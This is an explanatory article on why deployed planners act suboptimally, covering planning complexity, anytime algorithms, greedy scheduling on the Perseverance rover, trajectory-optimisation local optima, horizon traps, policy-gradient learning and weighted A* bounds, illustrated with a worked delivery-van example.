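# Why deployed planners act suboptimally, and how to judge what they do

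## What planners compute and what their guarantees promise

In artificial intelligence, a planner is a program that chooses a sequence of actions by comparing their predicted consequences. Planners route delivery vans, steer rovers and cars, pick moves in chess engines and order the steps that software agents take. Computer scientists have proved that many planning algorithms return the best possible plan, or one close to it. Most of these proofs assume that the algorithm runs to the end, but a car on the road has perhaps a tenth of a second before it must act, so the plan it follows is often worse than the best one.

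### A van, two junctions and five roads

A van has to get from a depot to a customer. Five one-way roads connect the depot, the customer and two junctions, A and B: depot to A (3 minutes), depot to B (4), A to B (2), A to the customer (9) and B to the customer (6). The *state* is where the van is, an *action* is driving down one road, and the *cost* of an action is the minutes it takes. Three routes reach the customer. Going through A alone costs 12, through A and then B costs 11, and through B alone costs 10.

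*The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions* (Hansson and Mayer, 1988) describes the general form of the problem as a set of states, a set of operators (actions) that lead from one state to another at some cost, an initial state and a set of goal states. A solution is a sequence of operators that leads from the initial state to a goal state, and its cost is the sum of the operators' costs.

The *optimal cost-to-goal* of a state, written J(s) here, is the lowest cost at which any sequence of actions gets from that state to the goal. One works it out backwards. J is 0 at the customer and 6 at B. At A it is the smaller of 9 and 2 + 6, so 8, and at the depot it is the smaller of 3 + 8 and 4 + 6, so 10. The rule is the same at every state:

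J(s) = the minimum, over actions a, of [cost of a in s + J(the state that a leads to)]

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. The optimal policy for the van is to drive from the depot to B, from A to B, and from B to the customer. A van that follows this policy never goes to A, but the action for A is useful if something pushes the van off its route. The *horizon* is how many actions ahead the planner compares. A planner with a horizon of one, and no estimate of what lies beyond, compares 3 with 4 and sends the van to A.

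If the van then drives straight on, it arrives after 12 minutes. Its *suboptimality gap* is the cost of what the planner did minus the lowest cost achievable from the same state, which here is 12 − 10 = 2 minutes. The ratio of the two costs is 1.2. Each of the van's two decisions added 1 minute to the gap. Driving to A raised the best achievable total from 10 minutes to 11, and driving straight on from A took 9 minutes when 8 was possible. When outcomes are certain, the losses from each decision always add up to the gap, because the J terms in between cancel.

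In a *Markov decision process* (MDP), an action leads to one of several states, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action, and the planner minimises expected cost. Suppose the road from B has a level crossing, so that the drive takes 6 minutes three times in four and 18 minutes otherwise. Its expected cost is 9, which brings the expected cost of the route through B to 13. The best choice is to go through A and straight on, at a cost of 12, even though the van would have arrived sooner through B on three days out of four. In a *partially observable* MDP (POMDP), the state itself is hidden. For example, the barrier may have been either up or down all morning, and the planner has only hints, such as the length of a queue. It chooses using a probability distribution over the possible states, which it revises with every hint. In both settings the gap is defined as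 before, with expected costs in place of costs.

### Guarantees at the deadline

Proofs about planners come in a few standard strengths.

| Guarantee | Content of the proof | If the deadline falls before the algorithm finishes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | The algorithm finds a plan if one exists | Possibly no plan; no limit on the cost of any plan there is |
| Optimal | The returned plan has the lowest possible cost | Usually no plan at all |
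| Boundedly suboptimal | The returned plan costs at most w times the optimum, for a stated w | No promise before the first plan; after it, the stated bound on that plan |
| Asymptotically optimal | The cost approaches the optimum as computation grows without limit | Often a plan, but no bound on its gap |
| None | Nothing | Often a plan, with only past performance to vouch for it |

Weighted A\*, a search algorithm whose user sets w, is the usual example of bounded suboptimality. With w = 1.2, it could return any of the van's three routes and still meet its guarantee. RRT\*, which plans robot motion by random sampling, and the tree search in many game engines are only asymptotically optimal, which allows a gap of any size at any given moment.

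The table roughly follows the order used in textbooks, which is a poor guide to how useful a planner is when time runs out. An optimal search stopped a millisecond before it finishes typically has no plan to return. Korf (1987), in *Real-Time Heuristic Search*, explained that the search algorithms of the time did not suit real-time use because they could not commit to a single move before finding an entire solution. A planner with no guarantee may have had a decent plan ready for some time before the deadline.

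It also matters whether the algorithm needs to know its deadline beforehand. Zilberstein (1996), in *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems*, surveyed methods for domains where computing the optimal answer is infeasible or not worth the money, and where a program therefore trades running time against quality. Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002), in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*, divide such programs into interruptible algorithms, which a user can stop at any time and query for a solution, and contract algorithms, which take the query time as an input. A contract algorithm sets its internal parameters, such as a search depth, to fit the time it is to have. Stopped at nine seconds of a ten-second contract, it may hold no solution whatever, and if the deadline moves to twenty it may be unable to use the extra ten. Designers put up with this because contract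 algorithms tend to be simpler to build and maintain. (In ordinary usage "anytime algorithm" means the interruptible sort.)

One can make a contract algorithm interruptible by running it repeatedly, doubling the contract each time (1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on), and returning the result of the last contract that finished. The worst moment to interrupt is just before a contract ends. For the 8-second contract, 15 seconds have passed by then and the best finished result had 4 seconds of work, a ratio of 3.75. The ratio approaches 4 as the run goes on but never exceeds it. No other schedule on a single processor has a better worst case, and Bernstein and colleagues proved that with m processors the best possible factor is (m + 1)^((m + 1)/m) / m, which is about 2.6 for two processors and approaches 1 for many. The factor applies to time, so on a single processor the interrupted planner does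 at least as well as the contract algorithm would have done with a quarter of the time. How much worse that is than using the full time, if at all, depends on the problem.

### Why exact optimality is usually unaffordable

This computation is easy for five roads and still takes little computing time for the map of a whole country, because a program can list the junctions and compute J for each one. It becomes difficult when the description of a problem is much shorter than the list of its states. For example, if the van carries 30 parcels and the state records which of them it has delivered, those thirty yes-or-no facts have over a billion combinations, even without including the van's location.

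Classical planning, in which outcomes are certain and the planner knows the initial state completely, uses short descriptions of this sort. In STRIPS, a planning language from 1971, a state is a set of facts, each true or false. An operator has preconditions, which must hold before it can apply, and postconditions, the facts it makes true or false. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) proved that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has any plan is PSPACE-complete. This means a program can decide it using memory polynomial in the size of the description, and every other problem with that property can be translated into it efficiently.

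The memory half of the proof works by repeatedly splitting plans in two. To check whether a plan of at most N steps leads from one state to another, a program tries every state as a halfway point and checks whether a plan of at most half the length covers each side. It splits each side in the same way until only single steps are left. The number of levels of splitting is the logarithm of N, so the program has to remember only a handful of states at a time, though it may run for an exponentially long time. For the other half of the proof, Bylander encoded an arbitrary memory-limited computation as a planning problem by turning each of the machine's transitions into operators.

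Restricting the operators does little to make planning easier. The problem remains PSPACE-complete even when each operator has at most two positive preconditions and two postconditions. Bylander conjectured that bounding the number of preconditions and allowing only one postcondition would make it easier, but Jonsson and colleagues refuted this for two preconditions in 2014, as Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues recount in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* (2026). With one precondition and one postcondition, the problem is at least NP-hard, but its exact complexity is still unknown, partly because it is unclear how long a shortest plan can get. For six facts, and so 64 states, the maximum is 39 actions, which Edelkamp and colleagues needed about two weeks on one processor core to establish.

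Deciding whether a plan of at most k steps exists, which is the optimal version of the problem, is also PSPACE-complete. By that coarse measure, finding the best plan is no harder than finding any plan. The difference appears in easier families of problems. The standard example is the blocks world, where a robot rearranges stacks of blocks on a table. It is easy to find a plan that puts every block on the table and then builds the goal stacks, but finding the shortest plan is NP-hard. In many practical problems, too, a plan is easy to find but the best one is hard to find, and these are the problems where giving up optimality is worthwhile.

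Nobody has proved that PSPACE-complete problems need more than polynomial time, although Bylander, like nearly everyone, assumes they do. The hardness results also concern the hardest instances that a language can express. *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) points out that many planners still succeed in a wide range of domains, and reports Bylander's explanation that successful systems exploit the structure of their particular domain. So anyone who blames a planner's bad route on the problem's complexity class would have to show that the particular instance was hard.

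Uncertainty about outcomes does not by itself make planning intractable. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) showed that computing an optimal policy for an MDP is P-complete when the input lists every state. The problem therefore takes polynomial time to solve, though parallel machines probably can't speed it up very much. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* examines the case where a short description replaces the list, as in STRIPS.

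Hidden states make planning harder, even when every state is listed explicitly. With a finite horizon the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, and Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis found that there is most likely no efficient way even to carry out an optimal policy on line, however much computation one does beforehand. According to *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards*, Madani and colleagues proved in 1999 that with an infinite horizon, whether a good enough policy exists is undecidable under all the main criteria, so no algorithm answers the question correctly in every case. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* reports that for several variants of the problem, polynomial-time algorithms either cannot or almost certainly cannot guarantee a policy within a constant factor of the optimum, or within a constant amount of it. In those variants,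 a designer who wants a bound on either the ratio or the gap from the van example has to give up efficient computation.

### Acting without the proof

In a second paper on real-time search (1988), Korf argued that an agent that must make each move in constant time has to sacrifice optimality, because finding optimal solutions necessarily takes exponential time. As far as anyone knows, that is true of the sliding-tile puzzles he used, though it is not true of road maps. His algorithm, Real-Time A\*, looks a fixed number of moves ahead, estimates the remaining cost at the edge of what it has searched, makes one move in the most promising direction and starts again. Korf proved it complete for finite problems with positive costs in which the goal is reachable from every state. On solution quality, he claimed only that each move is optimal relative to the part of the problem searched so far.

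Limited lookahead made solutions measurably longer. On the 8 Puzzle, which has eight sliding tiles in a three-by-three frame, a lookahead of 10 moves gave solutions averaging 42 moves, compared with an optimal 21. On the 15 Puzzle, a lookahead of 22 moves gave an average of 106, compared with an optimal 53. Nobody at the time could compute optimal solutions for the 24 Puzzle, so Korf estimated their length at about 100 moves; his program took about 400. Koenig, writing on real-time search in 1998, noted that no method can guarantee the shortest execution on its first attempt if it starts acting before it has solved the whole task.

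A planner may find the best plan early without knowing that it is the best. Hansson and Mayer separate finding the shortest path from verifying that no shorter one exists, and attribute the exponential running time to the verification. Their example is a robot that delivers mail in an office building and has eight hours for planning and delivery together. With enough offices and packages, the verification alone takes more than eight hours, so an agent with limited resources cannot guarantee an optimal round. The argument assumes a problem without helpful structure. If a quickly computed estimate that never exceeds the length of the shortest path equals the length of the plan in hand, that plan is optimal and the verification is complete. This rarely happens on large unstructured problems.

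Hansson and Mayer add a stranger argument, about an agent that has unlimited resources but would still rather not waste them. If the effort of searching counts towards optimality, the ideal search examines only the states along the best path. But an agent that has examined nothing else has no grounds for calling that path the best, and examining other states to check would make the search suboptimal. They conclude that search programs should maximise expected utility and stop promising optimal answers. They are defending *satisficing*, Herbert Simon's term for deliberating only until some solution meets a preset standard.

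The paradox is much weaker once one stops asking about single decisions. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) sets out four things that rationality might mean for a machine. An agent with *perfect rationality* acts at every instant to maximise expected utility, given its information. Computation takes time, so no such agent exists outside trivial environments. An agent with *calculative rationality* eventually returns what would have been the right choice when it began to deliberate. Most proofs of optimality establish something like this second property. The paper's example is a chess program that picks the right move but may take 10^50 times too long.

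*Metalevel rationality* optimises the deliberation as well. Under a time limit per move, such a chess program would examine the sequence of positions that leads to the best move it could find in time. But choosing that sequence also takes computation, and is often harder than the original problem.

*Bounded optimality* is a standard for choosing programs rather than actions. A given machine can run a finite set of programs, and the bounded-optimal one is the one that does best in its environment, though it may still make a bad move on a particular occasion. By this standard, a planner that sends the van on the 12-minute route could be faultless if no other program on the same computer would do better across all the deliveries. The standard is attractive but mostly unusable. Russell and Subramanian could construct provably bounded-optimal agents for a simple class of machine architectures,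 which they illustrated with an automated mail-sorting facility, but a car's planner is far from that simple. The gap from the true optimum is a weaker basis for blame, but one can compute it on problems of moderate size.

### A local optimum, an early stop and a wrong map

A planner's design can keep it from finding the best plan. Suppose the van's planner starts from the 12-minute route and can change it only by inserting a junction. It inserts B after A, which shortens the route to 11 minutes, then stops because no further insertion would improve it, although a 10-minute route exists. The 11-minute route is a *local optimum*, and the planner would still return it after another hour of computing.

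Suppose instead that the planner is set to check all three routes in turn but reaches its deadline after the first. It returns the 12-minute route. With slightly more time, it would have found the 10-minute route. The algorithm is sound, but the result is suboptimal because the planner stopped early.

Both shortfalls differ from a wrong model or a wrong objective. Greenwald and Zilberstein (2003), in *Resource-bounded and Time-critical Reasoning*, distinguish approximate reasoning from approximate modelling as ways of building a satisficing system, and the van example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose the planner's map gives 9 minutes for the road from B to the customer because of roadworks that ended last week. On that map the routes take 12, 14 and 13 minutes. The planner examines all of them, correctly picks the fastest, and sends the van through A and straight on to the customer.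 More time or a better search would not change this choice, but an up-to-date map would. An objective that counted litres of fuel when the customer cares about minutes could also lead the planner to choose this route. Someone who sees only the route and the 12 minutes cannot tell this planner from the one that ran out of time.

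## Planners designed to stop at a local optimum

The van's planner stopped at the 11-minute route because it could only insert junctions. If it could also delete them, it would drop A from the route through A and B and find the 10-minute route. The roads and travel times are the same in both cases, so whether a route is a local optimum depends on the changes the planner can try as well as on the problem.

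A designer can remove any particular local optimum by letting the planner make more kinds of changes, but the planner then has more options to check at every step. A round of twenty deliveries has 190 pairs that a planner could swap, 1,140 sets of three that it could rearrange, and about 2.4 × 10^18 possible orders. A planner that compared every order would avoid local optima, but it could not finish in any practical amount of time. Many designers therefore accept a local optimum from the start.

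### Greedy scheduling on a Mars rover

Since 5 October 2023, NASA's Perseverance rover has set its own timetable on Mars. People on Earth still choose the activities. The onboard planner decides when each one runs, when the rover sleeps and when the heaters come on. (It is separate from the generative AI behind the drives in JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).)

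Earlier rovers followed fixed timetables, which operators padded because they could not predict how long an activity would take or how cold the motors would be. *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of the Curiosity rover in which activities finished more than 20% early on average. The rover then stayed awake, using energy, until the next activity was scheduled to start.

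The scheduling algorithm is *greedy*. It makes the best available choice at each step and, as Gaines and colleagues explain, never moves or deletes an activity that it has placed. It first sets aside the communication windows and any activities already committed to run. Then it takes the remaining activities one at a time, in the priority order that the operators supply. For each activity, it finds when the necessary resources are free and any prerequisite activities have finished. It works out the heating that the activity needs, checks the battery, and adds awake periods. If all of this fits, it places the activity and goes on to the next.

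In an invented example of how this can go wrong, the rover has a six-hour window and two activities that cannot overlap. Activity A takes three hours and can run at any time. Activity B takes two hours and must start at hour 1. Suppose A has the higher priority and the planner puts it in the earliest free slot. A then occupies hours 0 to 3, which leaves no room for B. Starting A at hour 3 would have left room for both, but the planner can only add activities, not move them. With the priorities reversed, the same algorithm schedules both. It places B at hour 1 and then A at hour 3, the earliest slot long enough for it.

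A planner that backtracked would notice that B did not fit, return to A and try another slot. This is slow on the rover's computer, whose 133 MHz processor is shared among about 90 software tasks, some of them critical to the rover's survival. In *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars*, Reich and Chien (2025) report an estimated 30 seconds for each run of the scheduler and a hard limit of 60 seconds, and say that the scheduler does not backtrack because of these limits. JPL's engineers also showed that every run terminates and derived a formula for the running time. For a fixed number of heating periods, the time grows at most with the cube of the number of activities. Unrestricted backtracking can take exponential time, so the formula would no longer hold.

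In practice, the scheduler runs well within its limits. *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) reported an average of 6 seconds per run over more than 6,500 runs in the first year. At that speed, trying all 190 possible swaps of two priorities among twenty activities would take 19 minutes. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines) acknowledges that the simplifications make the planner less able to find an optimal schedule but leave computing time for everything else.

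The planner makes up for some of this by scheduling often. It starts a run on a timer and whenever a new plan takes effect, the rover wakes, an activity fails, or an activity ends well before or after its scheduled time. Between runs, a lighter program checks about once a second whether the next activity can start early or has to wait. Reich and Chien counted between 5 and 55 scheduling runs per *sol* (a Martian day), with a mean of about 16. Rescheduling corrects for durations and temperatures that differ from the forecast, but it doesn't correct a bad order of priorities, because every run uses the same order.

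In its first year of flight use, according to Gaines, the planner added nearly 800 metres of driving, and as much as 75 metres to a single drive. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports 384 plans covering 656 sols by 25 September 2025. Operators can mark activities as optional, to run only if time and energy are left over. In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, 96% of these activities ran successfully, adding about 7.7% to the rover's other activity. A later talk with the same title (Chien, 2026) reports that the totals had passed 400 plans and 700 sols by December 2025.

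The driving figures compare the planner with the padded timetables it replaced, so they do not measure its suboptimality gap. A planner can improve greatly on a poor baseline whether its gap is large or almost zero. The 96% figure doesn't measure the gap either, since operators decide how many optional activities to request and can learn how many usually fit. To measure the gap, someone would have to use a slower program on Earth to compute the best schedule for each of a set of past sols, given that sol's conditions.

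When greedy scheduling fails, an activity is missing from a schedule that seems to have room for it. Other faults can produce the same symptom. Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, counted 25 anomaly reports connected with the new system, six of them about failed activities. He attributes three and a half of the six to the handling of heating, one and a half to the flight software and one to a process on the ground. He does not list a bad order of priorities as a cause, but operators might not report one, because a planner that leaves out B in the example above is working as designed. JPL's engineers can rerun the scheduler on the recorded conditions to see whether greedy scheduling or another fault left an activity out.

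The usual remedy is to choose better priorities, which can be done on Earth, where computing power is plentiful. In *Optimizing Parameters for Uncertain Execution and Rescheduling Robustness*, Chi, Agrawal and colleagues (2019) simulated the execution of plans many times under uncertainty and used the results to search for better priorities, which did better than assigning them by a fixed rule. In the example, a few simulated days in which B never ran would be enough to justify moving B ahead of A. In a talk called *The Mars 2020 On-Board Planner*, Gaines (2022) describes the mitigation for the greedy algorithm as a ground tool that finds the best order. But later that year, Gaines and colleagues still called the simulation method a prototype and said the mission was considering a range of tools.

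The mission also limited what the planner could get wrong. In the first release, activities could start early or late but had to stay in the order people gave them. The second release allowed reordering. Waldram writes that the first set of restrictions saved energy but constrained the plans too much. Some features, including activities that expand to fill the available time, never went into use because they weren't valuable enough to operations to justify testing them.

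### Trajectory optimisation and the wrong side of an obstacle

The rover's planner builds a schedule from nothing, but planners for robot arms and drones often start with a complete path and adjust it. An arm with seven joints, each with 100 possible positions, has 10^14 configurations, too many to list. A trajectory optimiser instead starts with a guess, often a straight line from start to goal, and repeatedly makes small changes that improve the path's score.

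CHOMP, which Ratliff, Zucker, Bagnell and Srinivasa introduced in 2009, scores a path by adding a penalty for uneven motion to a penalty for coming close to obstacles. It moves the path in the direction that reduces the total fastest, spreading each correction over neighbouring points to keep the path smooth. TrajOpt, from Schulman and colleagues (2013), replaces the problem near the current path with a simpler one that has no misleading local optima. It solves that problem, then builds a new approximation around the result, limiting how far the path can move in each round. Both methods stop when no small change improves the path, but designers choose them because they can quickly produce smooth paths for robots with many joints.

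A single number is enough to show the difficulty. Let x be how far to the right of an obstacle's centre a robot passes, with negative values for the left, and let the cost be

f(x) = x^4 − 4x^2 + x + 6

The slope of this curve is 4x^3 − 8x + 1, which is zero at three places. The cost is lowest at x = −1.47, where it is about 0.56. It has another local minimum of about 3.38 at x = 1.35. Between the two, the cost peaks at about 6.06 at x = 0.13, where the robot would nearly hit the obstacle.

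Suppose the optimiser starts at x = 1 and each step moves it downhill by 0.05 times the slope. The slope at 1 is −3, so the first step takes it to 1.15. The next steps take it to 1.26, 1.31 and 1.34, and it settles at 1.35. It has found a good way past the obstacle on the right, and the gap is about 2.8. To reach the better valley, it would first have to accept a higher cost, which it never does.

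Any start to the right of the ridge ends at the same local optimum. If starts are drawn uniformly from −2 to 2, the chance of failure is (2 − 0.126)/4, or about 47%. The standard remedy is to run the optimiser from several starts and keep the best result. The chance that every start fails is about 22% with two independent starts, 2% with five and 0.5% with seven.

The calculation assumes that the starts are independent. Five starts that are all slight variations on x = 1 will all fail, and something similar can happen when a program makes its starts by adding a little noise to one straight line. Restarts also become less effective as the number of obstacles grows. Suppose there are ten obstacles in a row, each with the cost curve above, and each start picks a side independently at each obstacle. Only about one start in 560 will have the better side at all ten, so a 99% chance of finding the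 best path would take about 2,600 starts.

Modern hardware makes it more practical to run an optimiser from many starting points. NVIDIA's cuRobo, from 2023, does this in parallel on a graphics processor. A good first guess can help more than extra starts. A coarse search that ignores smoothness and decides only on which side to pass each obstacle can provide a path for the optimiser to refine. A designer can also add a change that crosses the ridge in one move. If the planner can reflect the robot's position, 1.35 is no longer a local optimum, because moving to −1.35 lowers the cost from 3.38 to 0.69. Ordinary descent then lowers it to 0.56.

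An optimiser reports that it has converged whether the local optimum it found is good or poor. Sometimes the path still cuts through an obstacle because every small change would make it worse, and the failure is obvious. More often the path is safe but takes the long way round. The easiest test is to run the optimiser again from different starting points. If the final costs differ, every plan that costs more than the lowest is suboptimal. If they match, that is weaker evidence that the plan is optimal, since all the starting points may have been on the same side of an obstacle.

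### Short horizons and the traps they leave

A *receding-horizon* planner plans a fixed number of actions ahead, carries out the first and plans again, as Korf's Real-Time A\* does. Engineers call this model predictive control. It suits vehicles and machinery because the planner gets fresh measurements before every action and never has to plan the whole journey in detail. But it has to rely on an estimate of what lies beyond the horizon.

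If that estimate were exact, a horizon of one would be enough, because the van could compare 3 + 8 with 4 + 6 at the depot and choose correctly. Traps come from errors in the estimate. Bagatella and Martius (2023), in *Goal-conditioned Offline Planning from Curious Exploration*, proved this for tasks in which a robot has to reach a given state. In their setting, the goal has a value of 1, and the value of any other state is the best expected value one action later, multiplied by a discount factor below 1. So if the goal is reachable from a state, some neighbouring state must have a strictly higher value. If a non-goal state looks better than all its neighbours, the estimate must be wrong.

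Suppose a robot stands at the end of a dead-end corridor and uses the straight-line distance to the goal to estimate how far it has left to travel. It has to back out of the corridor before it can go around.

| Steps back from the dead end | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight-line distance to the goal (metres) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

If the planner scores a plan by its final distance from the goal, then with a horizon of one, two or three steps the best plan is to stay put. With a horizon of four, a plan can reach the place 2 metres from the goal. Bagatella and Martius define the *depth* of a trap as the largest number of steps within which nothing better is reachable, so this trap has a depth of 3. They proved that a planner whose horizon is no longer than the depth stays in the trap. The proof assumes that the planner has an exact model, finds the best plan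 within its horizon, can stand still, and breaks ties between equally good plans by choosing the one that stays.

They also proved the converse: a horizon longer than the deepest trap always leads to a better state. This requires predictable outcomes and a planner that carries out its whole plan before planning again, which a receding-horizon planner does not do. In the corridor, for example, the robot is three steps from the better place after its first step back, and its horizon is four. If it can reach nothing better than that place, "wait, then leave" scores the same as "leave, then wait". A planner that breaks the tie by choosing the first will wait, replan, and wait again forever. A small penalty for every step spent away from the goal removes the tie.

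Bagatella and Martius looked for such traps in four simulated tasks: steering through a large maze, operating a kitchen, pushing an object, and pressing buttons in the right order. For each task they trained 30 value estimates on exploratory data. They planned 15 steps ahead and estimated how often the robot's path met a trap at least that deep. The median frequency for successful attempts was zero in three of the four tasks and never higher than the median for failed attempts. The difference was clearest in the maze. They detected traps by sampling nearby states, so the counts are noisy, and the correlation does not prove that the traps caused the failures.

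A machine stuck at a local optimum hovers, circles or oscillates somewhere other than its goal. A longer planning horizon can help, but the number of possible action sequences grows quickly. With five possible actions at each step, 15 steps allow about 30 billion sequences. Improving the planner's long-range estimates can take less computation. Bagatella and Martius built a graph of states that the robot had visited during exploration, kept only the links between states a short way apart, and replaced each long-range estimate with one assembled from short hops. The graph significantly raised success rates on a maze task and a button task, neither of which planning alone had solved. The method needs more computation when the robot acts, and the graph can introduce its own errors.

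### Why a suboptimal controller can still be stable

A planner in a fast machine may not have time to find the best plan, even within its horizon. Engineers long worried that this could make the machine unstable. A stable machine that starts near its target stays near it and settles there. The classical proofs of stability assumed an optimal plan at every step, but Scokaert, Mayne and Rawlings showed in 1999 that a feasible plan is enough if it improves sufficiently on the previous one.

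The argument requires every plan to finish inside a small region around the target where a simple backup controller is known to work. A plan's cost is the sum of its step costs plus a final cost that covers letting the backup controller finish the job. Suppose a plan has four steps that cost 5, 3, 1 and 1, for a total of 10, and ends exactly at the target, where staying costs nothing. After the machine carries out the first step, the rest of the plan followed by one step of standing still is a complete plan from the new position, and it costs 5. So before the optimiser does any work, there is a feasible plan whose cost is lower than the original's by exactly the cost of the step just taken.

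The optimiser may improve on that plan or run out of time, as long as it never returns a worse one. The cost of the current plan then falls at every step by at least the cost of the step taken. Because costs cannot be negative, the total cost of all the machine's steps is at most 10, the cost of its first plan. If every step taken while the machine is off the target has a positive cost, the machine must eventually reach the target. The full theorem also assumes that the model is exact and that plans starting close to the target use only small control actions, which rules out a large detour from a good position.

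The theorem gives no useful bound on the suboptimality gap. A stable controller may incur a cost of 10 even when the best plan from the start has a cost of 4. The theorem also doesn't help a planner with a short horizon escape a dead end. Every plan must reach the region around the target, so a planner with too few steps has no feasible plan to begin with. An engineer will at least notice this failure, which makes it better than having the robot stop in a corridor and report success.

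Some practical controllers never finish optimising their plans. In the *real-time iteration* scheme of Diehl, Bock and Schlöder (2005), the optimiser makes a single improvement to the previous plan in each control cycle. It does most of the arithmetic before the next measurement arrives, so that it can react to the measurement almost immediately. If the situation changes slowly compared with the control cycle, the successive improvements keep up with it.

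A planner that starts from its previous plan also inherits that plan's local optimum. In the earlier example of the robot and the obstacle, if a cart slowly closes in on the right, the term x in the cost becomes cx, with c rising from 1. A planner that only makes small improvements to its last plan stays on the right until the local minimum there disappears, when c reaches about 4.35. By then the difference in cost between the two sides has grown from 2.8 to 12, and the robot swerves to the left. Keeping a plan too long and then changing it abruptly is typical of this failure. The usual remedy is to run a second optimisation from a fresh start occasionally, and to switch when it finds a clearly better plan.

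### Policy gradients and exponentially slow learning

Policy-gradient methods do the search before deployment. They adjust the numbers that define a policy in small steps to raise its expected reward. Designers choose these methods mainly because the finished policy needs only one quick calculation per action and because the methods can learn by trial and error without a model of the world. But designers give up lookahead. In the goal-reaching setting of Bagatella and Martius, a network trained this way on a learned value estimate has the same objective as a planner with a horizon of one, so it can get stuck in a local optimum of any depth.

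Agarwal, Kakade, Lee and Mahajan (2021) proved that policy-gradient learning converges to the best policy under ideal conditions. The proof assumes that the policy has a separate adjustable number for every action in every state, and turns these numbers into probabilities with the *softmax* rule, which makes each probability proportional to e raised to the number. It also assumes exact gradients, a suitably small step size and starting points that cover every state. Learning reaches the best policy because any policy that is not optimal has some state where changing only the action taken there would raise the expected reward. If the policy visits that state and can change its action there without changing what it does in other states, it can improve.

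A neural network usually cannot change a policy's behavior in one state without changing it in others, and this alone can reintroduce local optima. Suppose a robot passes two junctions and turns right with the same probability p at both. Two left turns earn a reward of 1, two right turns earn 2, and a mixture earns nothing. The expected reward is 2p^2 + (1 − p)^2, which falls as p increases to 1/3 and then rises. A policy that starts with p = 0.2 therefore learns to turn left twice and earns half the maximum reward. If the policy could tell the junctions apart and remember its first turn, the theorem would apply and this local optimum would disappear.

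Even where the theorem applies, convergence can take too long to be useful. Mei and colleagues (2020) showed that after t steps the gap is at most a constant divided by t. The constant depends on how small the probability of the best action becomes during those steps, and it can be enormous.

Learning can stall when a reward depends on many correct choices in a row. Suppose a robot must choose left or right at each of twenty doors. A wrong choice ends the attempt, and only the twentieth correct choice earns a reward of 1. A policy that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. Improving the choice at one door helps only if the other nineteen choices are right, so the gradient for each door is about one two-millionth, compared with 1/64 if there were five doors. Each extra door halves the gradient, so the time needed to make initial progress grows exponentially with the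 number of doors. A program that estimates the gradient from actual attempts does even worse, because it learns nothing until its first success.

A small distracting reward makes the problem even worse. Suppose the wrong choice at the first door earns 0.1. A policy that guesses at the remaining nineteen doors earns about two millionths on average by carrying on, so gradient updates at first make the robot more likely to leave. It then reaches the later doors even less often and has less chance to discover that they lead to a reward.

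The difficulty in this example can arise even when the starting points are spread over the states. Li, Wei, Chi, Gu and Chen (2021) constructed decision problems with such starting points in which softmax policy gradients need a number of gradient steps at least exponential in the effective horizon, which is roughly how many time steps ahead rewards still matter. This holds even with exact gradients and a reasonable initial policy.

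When the reward curve goes flat in training, the planner may be stuck at a local optimum or improving very slowly, and the two problems need different treatment. Repeating the training from different random starts helps against local optima. In the junction example at p = 0.2, a new random start between 0 and 1 has a two-in-three chance of escaping. Restarting would help very little in the doors example, where nearly every start is hopeless.

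In the door example, the robot needs to explore better. A designer can start some attempts at the twentieth door, where a random choice succeeds half the time, and then move the starting point back one door at a time. Designers also commonly add a bonus for keeping choices random, which stops the probability of a neglected action from collapsing but slightly changes the objective. *Natural* policy gradients rescale each update so that rarely visited states no longer count for less. With exact gradients, this corrects the last door at full strength from the first step, however seldom the policy gets there, and then works back along the row much as one computes J for the van. But with sampled attempts, the robot still has to reach a door before it can learn about it.

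## Heuristic search cut off by a deadline

Unlike a planner that stays stuck at a local optimum however long it runs, A\* and its relatives find an optimal plan if they have enough time and memory. Most machines have to act before that search finishes, so engineers use versions that produce a rough plan early and improve it while time lasts. Some of these versions also give a limit on how far the plan could be from optimal.

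### Weighted A\* and its bound

A\* keeps an *open list* of states it has reached but not yet explored. For each one it stores g, the cost of the best route found so far from the start, and h, a *heuristic*, or quick estimate, of the cost from there to the goal. It repeatedly takes the state with the lowest f = g + h and *expands* it, which means adding the states one action away to the list. It stops when the state it takes is the goal. If h never exceeds the true remaining cost, the heuristic is *admissible* and the plan is optimal.

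Suppose the straight-line distance and the speed limit imply that the van needs at least 4 minutes to reach the customer from A and at least 6 from B. A\* reaches A with f = 3 + 4 = 7 and B with f = 4 + 6 = 10. It expands A first and finds a 12-minute route to the customer. Because B's f of 10 is lower than 12, it expands B next and finds the 10-minute route.

Weighted A\* multiplies h by a weight w above 1. With w = 1.5, A scores 3 + 6 = 9 and B scores 4 + 9 = 13. Once the search has expanded A, the customer has a score of 12, which is lower than B's, so the search stops with the 12-minute route after expanding two states instead of three. On large problems the saving can be very large, because the weight makes the search favour states that look close to the goal. Hansen and Zhou (2007), in *Anytime Heuristic Search*, note that weighted A\* often finds a nearly optimal plan in a small fraction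 of the time needed to find an optimal one.

The returned plan costs at most w times the optimum. The proof, which Ruml, in *Suboptimal Heuristic Search*, sets out in a few lines, starts from the moment the search takes the goal off the list. Unless the plan is already optimal, the first unexpanded state on some optimal route is still waiting there. Call it p (for the van, p is B). The search took the goal ahead of p, so

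cost of the plan ≤ g(p) + w × h(p) ≤ w × [g(p) + h(p)] ≤ w × optimum

The last step holds because an admissible h makes g(p) + h(p) at most the optimum. For the van, the four quantities are 12, 13, 15 and 15.

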